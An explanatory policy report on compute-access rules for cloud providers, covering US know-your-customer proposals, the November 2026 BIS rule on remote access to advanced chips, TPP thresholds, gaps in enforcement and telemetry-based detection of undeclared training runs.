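# Enforcing compute-access rules against cloud providers: information gaps, regulatory capture and outside technical expertise

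## Which rules govern access to AI computing power, and who applies them?

Compute-access rules are legal rules on who may use large amounts of computing power ("compute") to train or run AI models, and on what conditions. Most organisations that need a lot of compute rent it, so governments that want a say in its use have turned to the companies that rent it out, known as compute providers. The United States has gone furthest. Most of its rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Providers do much of the daily work of applying these rules. They have to find out who a customer is and sometimes turn the customer away.

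A US rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. A January 2024 proposal included a general duty to identify foreign cloud customers and a duty to report their large training runs, but neither had been adopted as of December 2026.

### Why AI developers rent, and from whom

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and each use of the model takes further calculations. Developers run these on AI accelerators, chips that do many such calculations in parallel. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a frontier model requires thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators. During training, the chips constantly pass intermediate results to one another, so at least with the technology of 2024, they must sit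 close together in a building with enough power and cooling. Such a building costs a great deal before it earns anything, and large operators run theirs more cheaply than small ones, which is why there is a market for renting computing power.

Computing power is usually rented as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer gets processing, storage and networking over the internet and chooses what software to run, including the operating system, while the provider controls the physical machines. A customer who pays to use a finished chatbot does not get that choice. Compute-access rules concentrate on IaaS because customers who can choose what to run can train their own models.

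The best-known providers are the large general clouds, or hyperscalers: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, with Alibaba and Tencent among the Chinese ones. They serve all kinds of customers, and most of their business is unrelated to frontier AI. Specialist AI clouds, such as the American firm CoreWeave, rent out mainly accelerators. Colocation companies supply space, electricity and cooling to firms that bring their own machines. They can meter a customer's electricity without knowing who is logged in to its servers. Resellers rent capacity from a provider and rent it on to others. A reseller may own no hardware but be the only company in the chain that has met the final customer. Some AI firms, such as Meta, own their data centres and use most of the compute themselves.

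Enforcement is awkward because one company may know the customer while another controls the hardware. Heim and colleagues would extend their proposed duties to firms that use their own compute, since a firm could otherwise avoid the duties by not calling itself a customer. The line between provider and customer is already blurry. OpenAI has had a close partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google, so a provider may have to check on a business partner.

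### How the rules measure compute

An operation is a single calculation on a chip, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers. The total number of operations a job uses is easy to confuse with the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The two differ in the same way that distance differs from speed.

US chip controls measure speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations (how many binary digits each number takes up). Multiplying by bit length adjusts for the fact that chips process short numbers faster than long ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China. The H200 peaks at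 about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). At 8 bits it runs about twice as fast, so its TPP is about the same. The main control threshold that BIS set in October 2023 was a TPP of 4,800.

Rules about training runs set thresholds by the total number of operations performed. The threshold in the 2023 executive order on AI was 10²⁶ operations. One H200 chip running at peak speed would take about 3,200 years to reach it. A group of 25,000 running at 40 per cent of peak, a plausible rate for a large training run, would take just under four months.

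The two measures require different evidence. Anyone who can count the chips in a data center can work out its computing capacity. Finding out what the chips were used for, and for whom, depends on usage records kept by the provider.

### Refusing, identifying, reporting

Some rules require a company to refuse certain customers, or to get a licence before serving them. These rules grew out of export control, which governments designed for goods that cross borders, and they have suited rented compute poorly. Since November 2023 a seller has needed a licence to export advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or with an ultimate parent there, even if the buyer operates elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).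 Heim and Egan (2023) observed in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS, that the controls did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips remotely. BIS still did not regard cloud services as exports in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note on a bill that would give the agency power over remote access.

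Other rules, called know-your-customer (KYC) rules and borrowed from banking, require the provider to establish who each customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. Reporting rules require the provider to notify the government when a customer does certain things, such as training a model above a certain size. That customer may be entirely legitimate, and the provider may continue serving it.

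In practice, these duties depend on one another. A provider can't refuse every Chinese-owned customer without knowing who owns its customers, and a report of a training run is of little use if it names only a shell company. A law that only tells providers whom to refuse therefore implicitly requires them to identify their customers, but lets them decide how thoroughly to check.

The government already controls the sale of chips, but Heim and Egan argued that rented compute is much easier to control precisely. A chip's seller has no practical way to see or change what the buyer does with it, whereas a provider can meter each customer's use and cut the customer off at any moment. They therefore recommended that providers check the identity of customers above a high compute threshold, refuse those on the Entity List (the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that raise security concerns),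 and report six-monthly totals by region for everyone else. The totals were meant partly to expose customers who split a big job into small ones to stay under the threshold. Heim and Egan opposed shutting out whole countries at that stage because they thought a ban would take business from American providers, push China towards self-sufficiency and send customers to less regulated places.

The argument that access to cloud compute can be controlled more precisely than access to chips seems right as far as it goes, but it depends on a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme. The comparison behind the argument lists control over who uses cloud compute as "possible" through such a scheme, and the United States still has no general one. Without it, a provider can cut off any customer but may not know which one to cut off.

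### The provider as regulated company and as informant

Heim and colleagues describe four roles a provider could play for a regulator. As a *securer*, it guards buildings, hardware and networks so that nobody steals a customer's model or data. As a *record keeper*, it stores information about who used how much compute and when, most of which it already needs for billing. As a *verifier*, it checks whether the customer is who it claims to be and whether the job on the machines is the one the customer declared. As an *enforcer*, it limits or cuts off access.

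They give an example of how the roles connect. Suppose developers must notify the government before training a model above some threshold, and one developer tells its provider that it is training several small models, each below the threshold. The provider checks this claim against its usage records. If they don't match, it can flag the case for investigation and may slow or stop the work in the meantime. They treat reporting to the government as separate from all four roles. A provider might keep records for years and hand them over only when the law compels it to.

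There are precedents. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding to some of them, and banks keep records, verify customers and block suspect payments. Heim and colleagues point out that far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can run a bank, which ought to make supervision easier. (It also makes each company harder to do without.)

One argument for using cloud providers to enforce the rules is that AI developers report on themselves and have growing reasons to obscure the results. Providers help because they have their own records, separate from the developer's report. But self-reporting is a problem with providers too. A provider earns money from the customers it is supposed to refuse, and if it checks them carelessly, most of the evidence is in its own files. The regulator therefore relies for information on a company it is also meant to police. Banks are in a similar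 position, and governments supervise them.

The four roles can also conflict. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide a customer's code and data even from the company running the machine. A provider that secures customers' work this way has less information to use as a verifier.

### How American law got here

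The idea of checking cloud customers' identities began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers for theft and espionage and moving to new ones before investigators caught up. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 (*Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*). It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

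President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to propose two further requirements for cloud providers. They would have to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, with an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They would also have to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. These requirements would bind providers only once a regulation took effect.

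The Bureau of Industry and Security published the draft of that regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. It would have required every American provider and reseller of IaaS to run a customer identification programme. They would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and the same details for "beneficial owners", meaning people who own at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. Providers could have designed their own procedures to suit their size and risks, and would have had to verify identities only for foreign customers and foreign owners.

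That last limit is a weakness because a provider would classify customers as American or foreign using information that came largely from the customers, and then verify only those it had classified as foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security evidently saw the problem, because it asked the public whether the required data would let providers distinguish American customers from foreign ones. Some commenters on an earlier outline had already said that skilled attackers would get around identity checks under any rule. The draft also left out the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, and it let a provider apply for exemption from the identification duties by showing that it followed good security practices against abuse.

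Under the draft, a provider would have to make a written description of its programme available for inspection. BIS asked for comment on whether it should also have to undergo audits or get the programme approved in advance. Borrowing from export control law, the draft defined "knowledge" to include awareness that a fact is highly probable, and allowed that awareness to be inferred when a company wilfully avoids finding out.

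On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reporting duty and the reseller checks. His own 2021 order, which called for the identity checks on foreign customers, remained in force, but the Commerce Department appears neither to have finalised the proposed rule nor to have withdrawn it. AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a 2026 commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, still describes oversight of commercial cloud activity as a glaring gap and notes that both administrations had proposed to fill it.

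A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a far more ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Earlier chip controls had covered particular destinations, but this one required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with terms that varied by country. Eighteen close allies got broad exceptions, arms-embargoed countries faced licence refusals, and most other countries got a national allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H200 chips. The rule also introduced the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, for closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists the rule's other main parts, including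 three new licence exceptions and revised terms for "validated end users", data-centre operators that BIS approves in advance. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

The rule added a warning sign for sellers of IaaS (rented computing infrastructure) to BIS's customer-screening guidance, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. The terms for approved operators were stricter. In the August 2026 version carried by CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces trade regulations, an operator needed BIS's permission to train a model covered by the weights control for a customer headquartered outside a list of favoured countries. Renting out compute to run finished models was still allowed, as was fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), up to a quarter of the operations used in the original training.

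This text was still part of the regulations in August 2026, even though BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which industry and allied governments had protested against. BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule only with the November 2026 rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the year and a half in between as a time of doubt about which parts still applied. During that period, the Commerce Department also drafted a possible successor that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, but withdrew it in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

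Some identity checks did take effect through export licensing. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), when BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it made licences conditional on buyers screening their own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises regulations, adds that exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and six other countries. These duties apply only to companies that want such a licence, and an American cloud provider that rents out chips in Virginia has no reason to apply for one.

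### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, also uses a compute threshold. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and the company that provides it must meet strict requirements. The threshold does not require the cloud company that hosted the training to identify the developer or refuse it service. Heim and colleagues mention that European data-centre operators with 500 kilowatts or more of computing equipment must report their energy performance to the authorities. Those reports show how much electricity a site uses but do not identify its customers.

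The evidence on China and the United Kingdom is thinner. In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed both among the governments attempting to impose new reporting requirements on AI firms and compute providers. In 2025, Lu said only that China may be considering compute-based measures. China's Cybersecurity Law does include a general real-name rule for internet services, but it was not written with AI compute in mind. Probably none of the three has an equivalent of the American restrictions on renting AI compute to particular foreign companies. This conclusion is provisional, because neither work surveys cloud regulation country by country and both predate the events of 2026. The differences between countries matter because a customer refused by an American provider can try one elsewhere, and Heim and colleagues say their scheme can succeed only if several countries adopt it.

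## What do US rules on remote access to chips require, and what do they leave out?

US export law still applies to American chips after they leave the country, so the United States can restrict their use in a Japanese or Malaysian data centre without waiting for local legislation. Until November 2026 it made little use of that power over rented compute, because BIS did not regard renting out a chip as exporting it. The rule that took effect that month limits what Chinese companies can rent abroad, but it does not stop them from renting chips inside the United States.

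### Why BIS did not treat renting as exporting

Export controls apply to items, meaning goods, software and technical information. An export takes place when an item leaves the country, physically or electronically. A customer who rents a server receives no item, because the chip stays where it is and the customer only sends in data and instructions and gets results back. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity in this way fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note. BIS treated hosted software similarly. A foreigner could use a program on an American server without any export taking place, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

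This is a reasonable reading of the word "export", but it fits badly with the purpose of the chip controls. BIS restricts these chips because of what people can compute with them, and people who rent the chips can compute nearly everything that owners can. A Chinese developer that rents 5,000 chips in Osaka can train the same model as one that owns 5,000 chips in Shanghai.

The gap became harder to defend as the rules on buying chips tightened. Under a rule that BIS restated in its guidance of May 2026, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy restricted chips, but it could rent the same chips from a nearby data centre. BIS had narrowed this freedom only slightly, warning in a policy statement of May 2025 that supplying chips to a cloud that trains models for Chinese companies might need a licence if the supplier knew the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction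 or military intelligence.

### How the November 2026 rule gets round the problem

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final rule", which means that it applies at once and the agency takes comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule runs to 132 pages and that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual consultation. The rule contains few references to AI because an executive order replaced the term with "super intelligence", or SI. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for a rule that the Treasury and the National Security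 Council wrote, therefore concerns what are usually called AI chips.

BIS added an end-use control in section 744.24 of the export regulations. This type of rule depends on what an item will be used for. A company now needs a licence to ship an advanced chip if it knows that the chip is going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of compute to certain customers. BIS did not declare renting to be an export, so the regulated act is still the movement of a chip.

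Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips to an operator in Japan, which plans to rent them to a Chinese AI company. American law applies even though the chips were made in Taiwan, because the United States claims jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the claim's worldwide reach when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The law also applies if the chips are inside a foreign-made server. Export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but BIS has removed that exemption for this control.

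The server maker needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the planned use at the time of the sale. The term is defined as broadly as in the 2024 draft on identifying cloud customers, so it includes wilful ignorance. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. A seller that asks no questions therefore risks liability, though one that asks sensible questions and is told a convincing lie probably does not.

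The next test is the customer's nationality. The control covers companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (including Hong Kong), Iran or North Korea. The test applies wherever the data centre is located. Johnson's report wrongly places the restricted data centres in the embargoed countries. The rule covers indirect as well as direct access, so the operator in Japan can't avoid it by renting the chips to a Singaporean reseller that then rents them to the Chinese company.

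The volume of compute is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster says the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a unified whole. Without that provision, an operator could avoid the limit by dividing one campus into two nominally separate data centres.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined. In the rule's introduction, BIS describes access for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, whereas Morrison Foerster describes access for companies, in the plural. An operator that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese customers is far below the limit on the first reading and above it on the second. The firm suggests that companies consider submitting comments on both the threshold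 and the method of adding up compute.

### Later changes, existing customers and exceptions

A control on shipments alone would be easy to avoid. The operator in Japan could buy chips to serve a local bank, then rent them to a Chinese company a year later. BIS covers this case through its controls on in-country transfers, which in export law include changes in an item's use or user within the same foreign country. If the operator starts to provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies, that change of use needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must get the licence, even if they played no part in the original sale. This part of the rule comes close to regulating the rental itself. Wiley Rein judges that BIS has materially narrowed its old position but not entirely overturned it.

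Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have not changed anything, so BIS wrote a separate provision for them. They must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies promptly will still miss the deadline if its application is pending on that date. The restrictions could cut off an operator's supply of new chips, which matters much less to a company that has all the chips it wants than to one that plans to expand.

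BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese customers outright. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone, because BIS does not regard them as the same kind of security threat. The exemption spares online retailers and social media companies much disruption, but it is hard to police. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains large language models, and both kinds of work can run on the same chips. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running and notice if that changes.

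The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a higher risk there that chips will be diverted elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Exporters don't need this licence for chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as they file certain reports. This exclusion apparently doesn't cover the control on remote access. An American cloud company could thus bring 5,000 H100s into Malaysia without a licence but would need one to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer.

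BIS also warns governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider responses such as import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower standing in the American export system. A small operator in a friendly country may worry more about how its own government will react to that threat than about American investigators.

### How much compute the threshold allows

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's speed, so the threshold limits how much computing capacity a customer can have at once, but not how much computing the customer can do over time.

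The standard H100 has the same peak speed as the H200 and therefore the same TPP, about 15,800. Nvidia advertises twice that speed, but its figure assumes the chip can skip certain zeros in the data, which the US measure does not count. At 15,800 TPP per chip, the limit of 12,000,000 TPP is about 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. A slower version of the H100, which Nvidia sells as a plug-in card, has about 12,100 TPP, so the limit is about 990 cards. Nvidia's later B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so the limit is about 330 chips.

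The total number of operations does not depend on the choice of chip. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. Large training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of peak speed, and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the calculation is:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year.

That is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US executive order. The figure could nearly double if the customer trains with 8-bit numbers, which raise the chips' speed but not their TPP.

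The limit of 760 chips is far below what a Chinese developer would need to train a frontier model, but it still allows a lot of useful work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. With 760 H800s, the same training would take about five months, so a developer could train another model of that size abroad without reaching the threshold. V3 is old by the standards of late 2026, but it was among the best openly available models when it came out.

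The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training. A company can avoid the threshold more easily when running a model, because it can divide its users among several sites. For example, it could rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators. The five data centres do not appear to count as linked, since they don't share resources as a unified whole. Training one model across all five would be much harder, because the chips would need to exchange results constantly.

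### What an enforcer would have to prove

A breach of section 744.24 has several parts, and the evidence for them is spread across companies and countries. The table lists what BIS would need to establish when an operator has rented compute to a Chinese customer without a licence.

| Fact to establish | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|
| The chips are of a controlled type and fall under American jurisdiction | The chip maker, the server maker and, where the goods left the United States, American export records |
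| Someone shipped the chips or changed their use after the rule took effect | The seller and customs authorities for a shipment; the operator for a change of use |
| The chips are in the data centre in question, or in one linked to it | The operator, which has the inventory and the network plans; an inspector could confirm part of this on site |
| The customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a covered country | The customer, company registries in several countries and the operator's or reseller's identity checks |
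| The customer's access exceeded 12,000,000 TPP | The operator, in its contracts, allocation records and bills |
| The customer was not just running a commercial recommender system | The customer; the operator may have partial evidence from usage patterns |
| The accused company had "knowledge" | The accused company, in its emails, sales notes and due-diligence files |
| Nobody had a licence for the transaction | BIS |

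BIS can check the last of these by searching its own database. It has decent access to evidence on the type of chip, because a handful of companies design nearly all of these chips and have strong reasons to cooperate. The facts that distinguish a lawful rental from an unlawful one are mostly in the operator's files, and the operator may be a foreign company with no staff in the United States.

The need to prove knowledge makes enforcement harder still. An investigator may show that a Chinese company used 3,000 chips in Osaka and still have no case against the server maker, if the maker had asked about tenants and the operator had given a plausible answer. The operator is a better target because it controls access and sends the bills, but it too may know only the reseller that signed the contract. To prove a breach, BIS would need evidence that the operator knew, or avoided learning, who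 the reseller's customer was.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can establish some of these facts more easily in advance, when a company wants something from it. For licensed H200 sales to China, BIS requires a list of intended remote users. It also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm what the chips can do. An operator in Japan that never applies for a licence provides no such list. The main reporting duty in the summary of the November rule concerns chips for American-owned companies in the five higher-risk countries.

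### What the rule leaves out

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed the rule in the committee's press statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The title overstates what the rule does, because the rule leaves gaps, the largest of which is that it does not cover the United States.

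BIS writes that the control applies to data centres "wherever located", but it also describes the target as overseas data centres, and the licence requirement covers only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. It therefore doesn't cover a delivery of chips to Virginia or a change of tenant there. A Chinese AI developer now needs someone to obtain a licence before it can rent 5,000 chips in Japan, but this rule doesn't stop it from renting them from an American provider in Virginia without one.

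One argument for treating data centres in the US and abroad differently is that American investigators can subpoena a provider in Virginia, and the government can order it to cut off a customer. Neither is simple in Japan. But investigators have to know whom to ask about, and the identity checks in the 2024 draft never took effect. That draft would have covered American providers but not their foreign subsidiaries, and the November rule restricts only data centres abroad. Together they would have covered most of the market, but only the November rule is in force.

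Ownership is another weak point. Companies must investigate any Chinese ownership or control, but the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A start-up with Chinese founders and a large Chinese minority investor could avoid the requirement by moving its head office to Singapore, if the move was genuine. BIS may intend this, since a rule against every company with some Chinese investment would catch many ordinary businesses. But the hardest cases will depend on where a company is really run from, which a cloud provider's sales department is poorly placed to determine.

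### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS regulates rentals through shipments and changes of use because the 2018 act gives it power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, after passing an earlier version in September 2024 that went no further. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, which does not appear to have become law. The design of the November rule supports this reading, since BIS would have had little need to base its control on the movement of chips if it had express power over remote access.

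The bill would allow BIS to write rules forbidding customers from renting chips, but would not itself forbid any rentals. The main practical gain is that BIS could restrict foreign customers' use of chips inside the United States. BIS could also make the rental itself the offence, which would remove two of the harder steps in the table above. Investigators would no longer need to identify a shipment or a change of use, or to show what a chip seller knew months before the customer arrived. A clear statute would also give the whole policy a firmer legal basis than a rule that stretches the concept of a transfer to cover a change in who rents the chips.

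The dispute over the bill's wording concerns its definition of cloud services. In standard technical usage, cloud computing includes rented hardware (IaaS), platforms on which customers build their own programs, and finished software used through a browser. All of these give someone remote access to a chip. If the definition covers them all, BIS could in principle require a licence for a Chinese company's subscription to a chatbot or an online accounting program, and a software company would have to worry about whether its servers contain controlled chips.

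A definition limited to rented hardware would miss a provider that offered "managed training", a service in which the customer uploads its data and a model design and receives a trained model. The customer would get the same result as if it had rented the hardware, without ever controlling a server.

The wide definition seems better if BIS applies it only above a certain quantity of chips. Hardly any subscriber to ordinary software uses close to 760 H100s, so a threshold like the one in the November rule would exclude almost all of them, whatever the service is called. However, the bill would leave BIS to decide whether to set a threshold, and companies have reason to be nervous about a broad power whose limits depend on later rules.

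The bill would create a power to forbid rentals, but that power would be of limited use if nobody had to tell BIS that a rental exists.

### Industry's objections and the replies to them

Comments on the November rule are open until January, so few industry objections are on record so far. Law firms have raised concerns for their clients, mainly about legal uncertainty.

BIS's new rule may retroactively change how earlier chip rentals are judged. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule includes assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely, and calls these assertions significant but contestable. Operators had relied for years on BIS's published opinion that renting out compute was not an export. BIS replies that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese-headquartered companies already needed a licence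 to receive the chips themselves. This is a good reason to have the rule but a weak basis for blaming anyone who rented out chips before it existed, because BIS would not have needed a new control if the old ones had already covered these rentals. Earlier deals could still have been illegal for other reasons, for instance if the supposed provider was a front and the Chinese customer really owned the chips.

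Operators with several sites have a more practical complaint, which is that they must work out which of their facilities count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that they consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Splitting up a network costs money and makes it less efficient. It may also weaken the rule, because an operator that cuts the links between four sites might be able to offer nearly 760 H100s to Chinese customers at each one. BIS could instead count capacity across everything an operator owns. That would be simpler to apply and harder to evade, but large cloud companies would need licences for what is, to them, a very small amount of Chinese business.

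The oldest objection, which Heim and Egan raised in 2023, is that broad restrictions send customers elsewhere and push China towards self-sufficiency. The November rule addresses the first concern better than a ban on American cloud companies would have, because it applies to the chips, whichever company operates them. A Chinese developer gains nothing by moving from an American provider in Japan to a Japanese one if both use Nvidia hardware. It can still turn to Chinese-made chips, smuggled ones or a data centre in the United States.

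The worry that the rule will push China towards self-sufficiency in chips is harder to dismiss. Every Chinese company that cannot rent Nvidia chips is a potential customer for a Chinese chip maker, and case-by-case licensing gives little assurance of future access to a company planning a data centre several years ahead. Supporters of the rule can reply that China's government was already promoting domestic chips, so cheap access to American ones would only have delayed Chinese AI developers' switch, and would have helped those developers in the meantime. How much the rule speeds up the switch depends largely on how many chips Chinese manufacturers can make and whether BIS approves enough licences to keep foreign data centres attractive.

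## What can a cloud provider see that a regulator cannot?

A provider that rents out chips knows who signed the contract, how many chips the customer uses and for how many hours. BIS learns these things only if somebody tells it. Economists call it an information asymmetry when a regulated company knows things relevant to compliance that the regulator does not.

BIS can't see who a provider's customers are, what their chips are doing, or how hard the provider tried to find out. Getting the provider's records helps BIS learn about the customers and their chip use, but much less about the provider's effort. A customer file marked "approved" looks much the same whether an employee spent a week tracing the customer's owners or two minutes copying a form. If a provider turns out to have served a forbidden customer, it will say the customer deceived it, whether or not it checked carefully.

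### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues used interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers to work out what data providers collect. They sorted the data into five layers and asked whether a customer could falsify each one. The table adds whether the provider could falsify it, because a regulator needs to know that too. A node is a single server, usually holding several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of nodes that can work together.

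| Layer | Does the provider hold it? | Could the customer falsify it? | Could the provider falsify it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity: name, address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Often | Yes, or it could neglect to check | Who claims to be renting |
| Billing: type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly | Yes, but its figures would clash with the customer's payments | The most compute the customer could have used |
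| Cluster: electricity use, traffic between nodes | Yes | Only by changing the job itself, probably at a cost in speed | Yes | Which machines are working together, and roughly how hard |
| Node: how busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Only by changing the job itself, probably at a cost in speed | Yes, because its own software reads the counters | What kind of job is running |
| Code and data | Normally not | The customer controls it | It has nothing to falsify | Which model the customer is training, and on what |

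A cloud provider holds many records of a customer's identity, but few are strong evidence. It may have a copy of a passport, a tax number, bank details, and the time zone and language of the device the customer logs in from. Nearly all of this comes from the customer, and a front company can supply a genuine registration number and bank account. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banks, which for a risky client can include commissioning an intelligence report on its owners. They consider this practical because very few customers rent enough compute to warrant it.

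Billing records are much harder for a customer to distort, because the customer cannot use 1,000 chips while the provider meters 100. They are usually enough to check whether a customer is within the capacity limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access, but the location of the customer's ultimate parent has to come from the identity layer.

### Telling training from other work

Enforcing rules on large training runs takes more than counting chips, because the same chips can train a model or run a finished one (inference). Workload classification means using technical traces to judge what kind of job a customer is running.

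The crudest way for a provider to identify a training run is to look at the customer's order. A customer that asked for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network in 2024 was probably planning to train a model. A provider can learn more from how the customer uses the chips. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep its chips almost constantly busy, pass data between nodes in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet. Some of this is also visible in power use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training typically holds thousands of accelerators at or near their rated power for several days to several months, while the load from inference varies at random.

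Providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such data already, to make their services run better. In 2022, researchers working with records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre could identify with 95 per cent accuracy which of ten model designs a job used. Heim and colleagues doubted that the result would hold in a commercial cloud. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

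Accuracy has since improved. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected data from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models. Once a second, they took nine readings that the chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work.

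Whether a 3 per cent false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how rare undeclared training is. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are undeclared training runs. The classifier would catch about 99 of them, but it would also flag about 300 legitimate jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. A long job produces thousands of readings, and combining them would help if the errors were random. It would not help with a legitimate job that resembles training, because that job would resemble training in every reading. Classification therefore seems a poor way to screen a whole cloud but a much better way to check a few very large customers, where an employee can follow up each alarm.

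The provider also has to choose how readily the classifier flags workloads. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to want every training run caught, even if that means more false alarms, and a provider to prefer a setting that flags fewer legitimate customers. Two providers using the same software could therefore differ greatly in diligence.

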